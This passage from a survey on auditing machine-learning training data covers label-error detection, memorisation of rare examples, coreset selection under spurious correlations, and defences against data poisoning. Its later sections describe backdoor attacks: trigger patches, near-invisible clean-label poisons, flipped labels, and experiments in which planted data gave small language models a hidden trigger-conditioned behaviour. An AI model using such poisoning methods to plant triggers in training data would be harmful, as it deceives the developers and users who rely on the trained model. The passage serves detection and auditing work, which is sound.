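An auditor can use the table to find some faults in the list of categories before looking at any images. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. This overlap is easier to spot from one large count in the table than from hundreds of separate images.

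The method assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that errors in the predicted probabilities are too small to push them across a threshold. A model is least likely to meet that condition on examples unlike anything in its training data, so this method is also weak on rare examples.

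### Errors in well-known test sets

The best-known application of confident learning is to test sets, whose labels researchers had often assumed were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten test sets and hired crowd workers to check the examples it flagged. Five workers saw each flagged example and chose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. The study counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the given label alone.

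| Dataset | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed wrong | Precision | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
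| 20news | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. If the researchers had deleted everything flagged, about half of the deletions on a typical dataset would have been mistakes, and four in five on CIFAR-10. Some of the wrongly flagged images were unusual views of ordinary things, such as a small part of an old sewing machine, or a runway seen from a cockpit and labelled as a plane.

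Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, only 1,428 were simple mistakes, where the workers agreed on the model's suggested label. Another 597 images fitted both the original label and the suggested one, 293 fitted neither, and the workers could not agree on the remaining 598.

The error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag. When Volkov and colleagues later re-annotated every ImageNet validation image, they found about twice the 2021 rate of wrong labels. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, so part of the difference may come from how each team defined an error. Reviewing the 5,440 flagged images at a minute each takes 91 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 50,000, but flagging probably missed many of the errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found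 that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

### Newer detectors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared detectors by having each one flag exactly as many training examples as there were wrong labels. A detector therefore flags one correct label for every wrong label it misses, so the share of errors missed equals the share of flags that are wrong.

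The most reliable method was new and needs only one training run. It averages the network's predicted probabilities over all its passes through the data, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average for any other label. This works because a network usually learns the correctly labelled examples first and fits the wrong labels later. The table uses datasets with real labelling mistakes to compare this method with the version of confident learning that flags the estimated number of errors for each pair of classes.

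| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by averaging | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate labels | 9.0% | 23.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 40.2% | 12.6% | 20.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Food-101N | 18.5% | 35.1% | 60.1% |

The better method is a clear improvement, but it still makes many mistakes. On the first dataset, it would flag about 4,500 of the 50,000 images, and over 1,000 of those would have correct labels. Pickler and colleagues also planted errors in clean data. When they gave 20% of CIFAR-100's images a wrong label chosen at random, the method missed 9.5% of the errors. When they instead gave all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label, it missed 17.7%. Tests with random errors can therefore overstate how well a detector would work on real data, where annotators tend to confuse particular pairs of classes.

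Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, can also help detect mislabeled examples. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) tested detectors on 19 tabular and text datasets after calibration. The tests used validation data with no wrong labels, which auditors seldom have.

No detector of this kind works well if the mistakes are common and consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents whose creators never specified the boundaries between categories. Annotators made the same mistakes throughout, so a model trained on the collection learned those mistakes and was confident in the wrong labels. Wilson's rule fails in the same way when three similar examples share a wrong label. The RVL-CDIP paper concludes that measuring the error rate requires human review.

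### The long tail

The strongest objection to deleting what a filter flags comes from a theory that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a large number of rare kinds of example that together make up a significant share of the data. Some of these kinds appear only once in the training set, and a network can do well on them only by memorising that one example. Nothing in the data distinguishes such an example from an outlier or an error. If this is right, a network that performs well on rare cases must also memorise some wrong labels, and a filter can't remove every wrong label without removing some useful rare cases.

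Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by measuring how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on that example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{predicts label of } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{predicts label of } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because the network can learn the same thing from other bee pictures. A mislabelled picture scores near 1, because a network trained without it would not predict its wrong label. A correctly labelled but very unusual picture can also score near 1.

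Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of ImageNet, rather than retraining without each image in turn. Each image's score was the fraction of networks trained with it that classified it correctly, minus the same fraction for networks trained without it. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or higher. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

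Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. So the memorised images helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though they included the errors. The difference is modest, but it is averaged over the whole test set, and the theory predicts that the harm falls on rare cases.

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for those cases directly. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image noticeably raised accuracy on a particular test image. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on only one training image. They then trained networks without the paired training images, which made up at most 2% of the data.

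| Test images | Trained on all data | Trained without the paired images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the lost accuracy was on the 888 images. A developer watching only overall accuracy would see a 2.5-point drop and could miss the 27-point drop on the cases that the deleted images supported.

Part of this effect comes from flaws in the dataset. The most influential pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so the network was partly recognising pictures it had already seen. But over 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs, as the theory predicts.

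A filter that measures distance with the audited network's own embedding would probably miss many wrong labels, because the mislabelled images would sit near others with the same label. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its embedding and retrained only the final layer on random samples. With this method, 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because the embedding had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label.

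### Forgetting as a way to tell errors from rare cases

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tried to separate errors from rare examples by adding a second stage of training. They split the data in half and trained a network on the first half until it reproduced every label. They then continued training it on only the second half and recorded when it stopped giving each first-half example its original label.

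In the second stage, the network should forget mislabelled examples sooner than rare ones. Suppose an ordinary cat in the first half is labelled "dog". The second half contains many similar cats with the right label, and each of them pushes the network towards calling the first one a cat, so it soon forgets the wrong label. A rare animal in the first half has no similar examples in the second half, so little pushes the network away from its label. Maini and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model. But if training continues indefinitely, the model forgets the rare examples as well, so the method depends on stopping in time.

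To test it on errors, they gave 10% of the examples in several image datasets a random wrong label. The table reports AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random ranking would score 0.5. The second column shows the best of four measures taken during ordinary training.

| Dataset | Best ordinary measure | Forgetting time | Forgetting and learning time combined |
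|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time alone was better than the ordinary measures only on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Forgetting time's main advantage is that it is less likely to flag rare examples. Maini and colleagues built a dataset in which each class contained five subgroups, with sizes falling from 500 images to 32. Networks took longer to learn the smaller subgroups, so a filter that deleted slow-learned examples would have removed a larger share of them. Forgetting time was barely correlated with subgroup size.

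Accuracy followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, deleting the examples that the network learned last lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones. Deleting the examples it forgot first lowered accuracy less than random deletion, and raised it when the data contained wrong labels.

The method also worked on film reviews. Maini and colleagues list ten sentences that a language model forgot early, and all ten had the wrong label. "Lacks depth", for example, had the label "positive".

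However, forgetting does not separate errors from every kind of exception. Maini and colleagues also trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes. The images it forgot earliest included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. Their labels were correct, but the network had come to rely on the background. The second half was probably full of planes against blue sky, which pushed the network to label a horse on blue as a plane, just as the correctly labelled cats would push against a wrong label. A filter based on forgetting would delete these bias-conflicting examples, which reveal the spurious feature, and leave a dataset in which the background predicts the label even better.

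The result also depends on how fast the network learns in the second stage, because it forgets nothing if it learns too slowly and may forget everything if it learns too fast. At ordinary settings, the forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between runs of the same network and 0.63 between different kinds of network.

### Reviewing the rejects

A reviewer who looked through the images forgotten first would see horses on blue backgrounds and planes on green ones, and could guess what the network had learned. This would be much less likely if the reviewer saw only the cleaned set. Developers who filter data before an audit should therefore keep the removed images, which are evidence about the classifier as well as the labels.

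In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) collected the ImageNet validation images that classifiers got wrong and checked them against the complete re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong by Guo's definition. The recall figures below are derived from Guo's results.

| Pile | Images | Precision | Recall | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network wrong | about 12,500 | 28% | about 63% | 208 hours |
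| All 66 networks wrong | 1,892 | 61% | about 21% | 32 hours |

A stricter filter gives the reviewer fewer examples, and a larger share of them are errors, but it leaves most of the errors in the data. Even among the images that all 66 networks got wrong, 39% had valid labels. Two-thirds of those validly labeled images showed objects from several classes, so the networks may have predicted the class of another object in the picture.

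Guo also used human labels to recover difficult but correctly labelled images from a larger set of 5,735 that at least 50 of the 66 networks got wrong. According to two separate re-annotations, 444 of these images showed only the labelled class. Other classifiers got 44% of the 444 right, compared with 22% of the full set. A filter would probably have deleted most of the 444, which would fit within a review budget of 500.

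Reviewers found a similar mixture of errors and valid cases in other kinds of data. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026), reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious handwriting samples in each part of several datasets, and the samples that were not errors were valid but hard to read. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding wrong labels on software tests. When 30% of the labels were wrong, typically more than half of the cases the method sent back to a person were mislabelled, compared with 30% for random picking.

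In *SynthAVE* (2026), language models labelled the attributes of products in online shops, and an expert reviewed the 11.1% of labels that were disputed. About two-thirds of these were wrong. Correcting them reduced the estimated error rate of the whole dataset from 9.5% to 2.1%, assuming the expert was always right. Deleting all the disputed labels would have given almost the same error rate but lost the third that were correct, which were probably among the harder cases.

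AI models can do some of this sorting, but they tend to miss errors on unfamiliar kinds of image. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On images that classifiers had misclassified, this method had 86% precision and 68% recall. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the two models together found only one of the 14 errors a human annotator had found.

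Reviewers also need more choices than keeping or deleting. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on measurements extracted from scientific papers, recommends accepting a flagged value if there is a good explanation for it, repairing it if someone can verify the correction, and holding it with a stated reason if nobody can decide. The paper ranks records by suspicion so people need to read only a few hundred out of ten thousand, and attaches the source passage so each check takes seconds. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) ranks labels by how much correcting them would change the final result, which reduces the number of expert checks. This ranking suits a reviewer who wants an accurate total, but it could put a rare group last if the group hardly affects that total.

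With a budget of 500 examples, a reviewer could spend 100 on a random sample of the rejects. If 60 of them had wrong labels, the filter's precision across all the rejects would be between about 50% and 70%, with 95% confidence. The other 40 would show the reviewer some of the genuine cases the filter was about to delete. The developer should also report how many examples the filter removed from each class. If it removed 1% of most classes but 30% of one, that class has either bad labels or unusual variety, and reviewing a few dozen of its rejects would usually be enough to tell which.

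Some of the human review should cover examples that the filter kept, because it never rejects consistent mistakes like those in RVL-CDIP. For SynthAVE, a check of 400 undisputed labels put their error rate at an estimated 2.4%. Errors in undisputed labels account for nearly all of the mistakes that remained after the expert's review.

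## Experiments with known spurious patterns and planted examples

On ordinary data, nobody knows how many harmful patterns are missing from a reduced set. Researchers therefore use data with a known spurious feature, or plant examples, and check which of these examples a selection method keeps. In this section, faithfulness means how accurately a network trained on the subset classifies each group of new examples. For planted examples, it also means whether that network learns the pattern they contain.

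### Random sampling as the baseline

If a pattern occurs in a fraction $p$ of the training examples, a random sample of $n$ examples contains it at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 100 examples has about a 10% chance of including a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of the data. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 examples, or 50 hours of reading at a minute each. In general, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ examples for a pattern that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the data.

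| Share of the data | Chance in 100 examples | Chance in 500 examples | Examples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 22% | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 29,956 |

Seeing one example may not be enough, because people recognise a pattern when it repeats. A sample needs about 6,300 examples to have a 95% chance of including at least three with a pattern that occurs in 0.1% of the data.

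A selection method helps an auditor find a pattern only if the pattern is more common in the selected set than in the full data. For 500 selected examples to include at least one example of the 0.1% pattern with 95% probability, the method has to make the pattern about six times as common. Unlike with random sampling, the proportions in the selected set are not estimates of the proportions in the full data.

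### Scores for difficulty and distance

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, by Dharmasiri and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of selection methods with random sampling. It covers eight image datasets and two text datasets, each with a known spurious feature. In UrbanCars-C, for example, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and 95% of the cars appear beside an object that matches their class.

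They gave every training example a score in five different ways. Three of the scores come from a network trained on the full data:

- EL2N measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the label.
- Uncertainty measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.
- The forgetting score counts how often the network learns an example and then gets it wrong again.

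The other two use an existing embedding. SelfSup groups the examples into clusters and measures each example's distance to the nearest cluster centre. SupProto measures each example's distance to the centre of its own class.

In symbols, the EL2N score of an example $x$ is

$$\text{EL2N}(x) = \lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the network gives a waterbird on water a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird, the two lists differ by 0.1 in each place and the score is 0.14. If it gives a waterbird on land only 0.2, the score is 1.13.

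Four of the five selection policies kept the highest-scoring (hardest) examples, the lowest-scoring (easiest), those nearest the median, or a mixture from 50 score ranges. The fifth selected examples at random. For comparison, Dharmasiri and colleagues also built group-balanced sets, using group labels that an auditor would not normally have. All the policies kept equal numbers from each class where the data allowed it.

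EL2N tends to give bias-conflicting examples high scores because networks often learn the background before they learn the bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove this for a simplified two-class network. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that follow the spurious pattern, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and the proper one. If

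$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

then early in training the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every example that follows the pattern and above it on every exception. A network that gave both classes equal probability would have a loss of exactly $\log 2$. With $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

An ordinary duck on land can therefore score as harder than a very unusual duck on water. Fazla and Hashemi found that EL2N scores changed considerably when they removed the backgrounds. They also looked at pairs of photographs that were very similar under two embeddings, and the pairs shared a background even when the birds looked quite different.

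### Whether selected sets contain the exceptions

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how well each score ranked bias-conflicting examples above the rest. They used average precision, which takes the share of bias-conflicting examples from the top of the ranking down to each bias-conflicting example, then averages those shares. For a random ranking, average precision is about equal to the share of bias-conflicting examples in the data. On Waterbirds, the forgetting score reached 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for random ranking. On UrbanCars-C, the forgetting score reached 13.8%, while SupProto reached 5.2%, hardly better than the 5.0% for random ranking.

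On the more realistic datasets, the distance scores generally gave little information about the exceptions. This may be because a waterbird on land can be grouped with other birds on land, so its distance from the cluster's centre is not unusual.

To measure the spurious pattern within a selected set, they defined the bias level:

$$\text{bias level} = \max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

Here $y$ is a class and $a$ is a value of the spurious feature, such as a water background. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, compared with 25.9% of all birds, which gives a level of 3.67. A level of 1 would mean the background was unrelated to the class.

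The measure also depends on class sizes. A random 10% of Waterbirds has a bias level of only 1.87 because the selection kept equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, even though nearly all its waterbirds are still on water. With two equal classes and a share $c$ of exceptions in each, the bias level is $2(1-c)$. The table uses this formula to convert the reported levels into approximate counts for 10% subsets of UrbanCars-C, which contain 800 images each.

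| Selection | Bias level | Share of exceptions | Exceptions in 800 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest by EL2N | 1.54 | 23% | 184 |
| Random | 1.92 | 4% | 32 |
| SelfSup, all policies | 1.92–1.93 | 3.5–4% | 28–32 |
| Easiest by EL2N | 2.0 | about 0% | about 0 |

The hardest examples contain nearly six times as many exceptions as a random sample, which helps a reviewer find them, while the easiest contain almost none. Selecting by SelfSup is like sampling at random, so it is unlikely to leave out the exceptions but doesn't make them easier to find.

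### Training on the selected sets

The same study trained a network on each subset and measured the network's worst-group accuracy. The table gives the Waterbirds results for EL2N, with percentages of the data converted to image counts.

| Share kept | Images | Hardest | Easiest | Random | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 31.9% | 24.8% | 44.7% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 480 | 68.5% | 29.1% | 40.5% | 88.6% |
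| 40% | 1,918 | 74.6% | 30.2% | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| 60% | 2,877 | 73.2% | 26.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |

The 10% subsets fit a review budget of 500 images. A 2% subset, the smallest size in the study, has 96 images, which one person could review in about an hour and a half. The group-balanced sets probably get worse as they grow because Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, too few to keep a large set balanced.

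The network trained on the 240 easiest images had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of only 24.8%. Easy examples are typical ones, with the expected bird on the expected background, so a network can learn to classify them by either the bird or the background. The two bias-conflicting groups together make up only about 5% of the data, so a network that used only the background would still have an average accuracy of about 95%. A developer who checked a small set of prototypes by average accuracy alone could miss this failure.

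Training on the hardest examples fails for other reasons. On Waterbirds, training on the hardest 5% also lowered average accuracy, to 85.2%. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, it gave an average accuracy of 11.1%. This is far worse than random guessing between two classes, so the network had learned something close to the opposite of the right rule. One would expect this if many of the hardest comments have wrong labels or contradict the usual signs of toxicity.

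Five percent of CivilComments is about 13,000 comments, so the number of examples alone does not explain the failure. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this by choosing the same number of images from every group but taking the hardest in each. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, these sets gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than that of balanced sets chosen at random. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several cases where the hardest set had failed. *Data Pruning* (2026) also reports catastrophic accuracy losses from keeping the examples with the highest EL2N or forgetting scores when many labels are wrong.

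Training on the hardest 40% of examples by EL2N gave better worst-group accuracy than training on a random 40% on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. At 5%, the hardest examples did better than random ones on two datasets, the same on one and worse on seven. On a dataset of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, the easiest examples did far better than the hardest at both sizes. A developer who doesn't know the spurious feature can't tell in advance which selection policy will work.

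### Reading a set and training on it

Dharmasiri and colleagues measured what the subsets contained and what networks learned from them, but nobody read the subsets. A subset that works well for training a network may be of little use to a reader. In a group-balanced subset, about half the waterbirds are on land, so a reader has no reason to suspect that the original network relies on the background. Training on the easiest images produces a very poor network, but nearly every waterbird in those images is on water, so a reader can easily see the spurious pattern.

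Fazla and Hashemi's own selection method shows the difference particularly well. It trains two networks:

1. The first network gives extra weight to the examples it already finds easy, so it learns mainly the background.
2. The second network trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, which pushes it to learn what the background does not explain.
3. The method then fills the subset with examples that the first network found hard. If there is room left, it adds others according to how hard the second network found them.

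The method needs no group labels. With 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images that one person could review in a day, an ordinary network reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for a network trained on all the data with the classes weighted equally. But the subset explains the original network poorly, because the network trained on it behaves better. Correcting the bias during distillation had the same drawback.

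A reviewer could learn more by comparing selections than by looking at any one of them. If the waterbirds that are easiest for a network are all on water and many of the hardest are on land, the contrast points to the background. A random sample can then show how common the exceptions are. A reviewer who can look at 500 images might choose 150 easy ones, 150 hard ones and 200 random ones. If 10 of the 200 random images were exceptions, the 95% confidence interval for their share of the full data would be about 3% to 9%. Studies with human reviewers would need to test whether people notice the contrast.

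Auditors often receive a network that has finished training, when its loss no longer separates the exceptions from the rest. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a way to find the exceptions at that stage by making a fixed change to every training image and checking whether the network's prediction flips. The network classifies ordinary examples by a shared rule but has fitted each exception separately, so its predictions on exceptions flip more easily. Rebalancing Waterbirds with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with true group labels. The method works without prior knowledge of the spurious feature, so a reviewer could use the examples it finds to identify that feature.

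The numbers in these papers are hard to compare. Ordinary training on all of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% in Kumar's paper and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's. Training on only the hardest 10% of examples, as ranked by EL2N, gave 88.1% in Fazla and Hashemi's paper and 68.5% in Dharmasiri and colleagues'. Both papers found that training on the hardest examples worked much better than training on the easiest on this dataset, but the size of the benefit depends on how the networks are trained.

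### Removing a few influential examples

A spurious feature can cause serious harm even if few examples contain it. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images from one class of CIFAR-10, which was 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line on test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

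The result depended on which 100 images they marked. They had ranked the images beforehand by how hard each one was to learn without the line. The network misclassified almost none of the test images when the line was on the easiest 100, and nearly all of them when it was on the hardest 100.

Networks rely on a feature to the extent that it reduces their errors. An easy picture of a ship, for example, already gives the network enough information to label it correctly, so the line adds little. In the experiment with easy images, the network relied on the line early in training and later stopped, but when a picture is hard to recognise, the line remains the best clue.

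The same thing happened with text. Mulchandani and Kim used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They removed all the examples containing negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions, or 0.05% of the 191,504 training examples.

| Where "never" was added in training | Worst-group accuracy |
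|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

A random sample of 500 training examples has only a 23% chance of including one with the added word. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 5,700. This is discouraging for auditing by random sampling, since a pattern this rare almost completely changed the network's behaviour on sentences ending in "never".

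Removing the influential examples can reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious pattern. In a task to classify celebrity faces as male or female, half of the male training faces and none of the female ones had glasses. Mulchandani and Kim considerably improved worst-group accuracy, measured on women with glasses, by removing the hardest 10% of the images of men with glasses. Removing as many as 97% of those images, starting with the easiest, did not help.

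Removing the hardest faces in each class also worked, even without knowing which faces had glasses. But faces with glasses were spread about evenly from the easiest to the hardest, so someone reviewing the hardest 500 would see them no more often than in a random sample. In the original MultiNLI data, the hardest quarter contained only about 15% of the examples with the spurious negation words, while the easiest quarter contained almost half.

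On Waterbirds, removing the hardest images would be a mistake, because most of them are exceptions to the spurious pattern, with birds on the unexpected background. This feature is so strong that even unusual birds are easy to classify when they appear on the expected background. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove only hard images that followed the spurious pattern. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%.

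Deleting the hardest training examples can remove either those that teach the classifier a spurious pattern or those that contradict it. An auditor who doesn't know how strong the spurious feature is should read a sample of the hardest examples before anyone deletes them.

### Planted examples

An attacker who can alter training data may plant examples that teach a network to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. This behaviour is called a backdoor. The network still performs normally on inputs without the trigger, so the usual tests of accuracy and agreement do not reveal the backdoor.

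*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) found that networks learn planted examples quickly and soon classify them with high confidence. Selection methods that favor examples with uncertain predictions therefore tend to leave the planted ones out, while methods that aim to cover every region of the data are more likely to include them.

This is compatible with the experiment in which a line on hard images did the most damage. Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty before they added the line, and a trigger can make a hard image easy to classify.

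Selecting uncertain examples at a single point in training was unreliable and often left many planted images in the set. Zhao and Wressnegger instead added up the network's uncertainty over many rounds of training. They also made the network partly unlearn the uncertain examples, which widened the gap between those and the planted ones. In tests with eight kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, their method kept a little over half of the images, and at most about 0.5% of the kept images were planted. The trigger worked on networks trained on these sets 1.8% of the time on average, compared with at least 95% without the defence. These networks were just as accurate on normal images.

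This method works very well for training a safe network, but a reviewer who saw only the selected set would find almost no trace of the attack, because the evidence is in the examples left out. In most of these tests, 5% of the 50,000 training images were planted, so planted images would make up roughly a tenth of those left out. Their share should be larger among the examples that were easiest for the network. As with noise filters, developers should keep the examples that the method removes.

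Reviewers may see nothing wrong even when the set they read contains the planted examples. *SAGE* (2026) considers attacks that leave every label correct and change the images so little that a human inspector would not find them obviously unusual. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told what to look for did no better than chance at picking the planted image out of five. Reading a small set cannot protect against such attacks, even if the set is well chosen.

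Automatic detectors do better. *SCR* (2026) reports a detector that found at least 98% of the planted examples in every setting tested, with an average false alarm rate below 2% on each of three datasets. It removed nothing from the original, unpoisoned datasets. Every earlier detector in the comparison failed against at least one kind of attack on each dataset.

A low false alarm rate can still produce a long list if planted examples are rare. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 examples are planted, and a detector catches 98 of them with a false alarm rate of 2%. It would also flag about 1,000 clean examples, and a reviewer who couldn't see the trigger could not tell the two groups apart.

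### Planted labels

Some attacks change only labels, and these are easier for a person to see. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that gives 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images a wrong label. In one version, 1,297 of the 1,500 images show trucks, and most of the new labels are "deer". A random sample of 500 training images would include about 13 mislabelled trucks, so a careful reader would probably notice the problem. In another version, nearly all the altered images are dogs labelled "cat", which a reader could take for ordinary mistakes.

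Condensation would tend to keep these images. Noise filtering should remove them, but its success depends on the embedding. Dey and Islam scored each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. The table gives the AUC of this score for the version with dogs and cats. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Embedding used to find neighbours | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the altered labels | 0.546 |
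| DinoV2, trained without these labels | 0.967 |
| Same kind of network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The network's own embedding placed the mislabelled dogs among the cats, which hid the wrong labels, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiment. An auditor should therefore look for wrong labels with an embedding trained without them, even when the aim is to explain a network that was trained on them. The last row is only a check on this explanation, because someone who already had the correct labels would not need to look for wrong ones.

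This check can also give a reviewer a short list. In the version with trucks, 396 images had a label that differed from those of all 20 of their neighbours in an embedding, as did 156 in the version with dogs. At a minute per image, the longer list would take under seven hours to review.

Finding more of the planted labels does not always produce a safer network. Dey and Islam tested four pairs of classes, and confident learning ranked the planted labels better than a method based on class averages for two of them. But when they retrained the network on the dog and cat data that each method kept, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after confident learning. Some planted labels evidently matter more than others. The class-average method still left about a quarter of the attack in place on the three harder pairs, and it was the first to fail when the attacker knew how the defence worked.

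### Planted examples that need clean data

Auditors might test a suspicious group of examples by training a network on those examples alone and checking whether it misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that this test can miss a backdoor. In its experiments, planted data that had little effect on its own created a backdoor when combined with clean data of the same kind.

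Most of these experiments used small language models, with about four or eight billion parameters, rather than classifiers. In one, a model that had been told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Someone who read all 5,000 would have seen only numbers and no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned the other names they tried.

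They also tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. The planted examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and counted how many were classified as 7.

| Data added to the planted set | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
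|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

The planted digits made the classifier label nearly every patched 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, with or without the clean data. The clean data spread this behaviour to digits the attacker had never altered. A test on the altered classes would have found the backdoor in either case, but a test on the other classes could have missed it.

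Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the planted data, the trigger always appears together with the ordinary features of the task, so training can attribute the unwanted behaviour to either. It tends to choose the ordinary features, which are stronger. Clean examples have the same ordinary features without the unwanted behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. With $n_p$ planted examples and $n_c$ clean ones, the strength of the backdoor is

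$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

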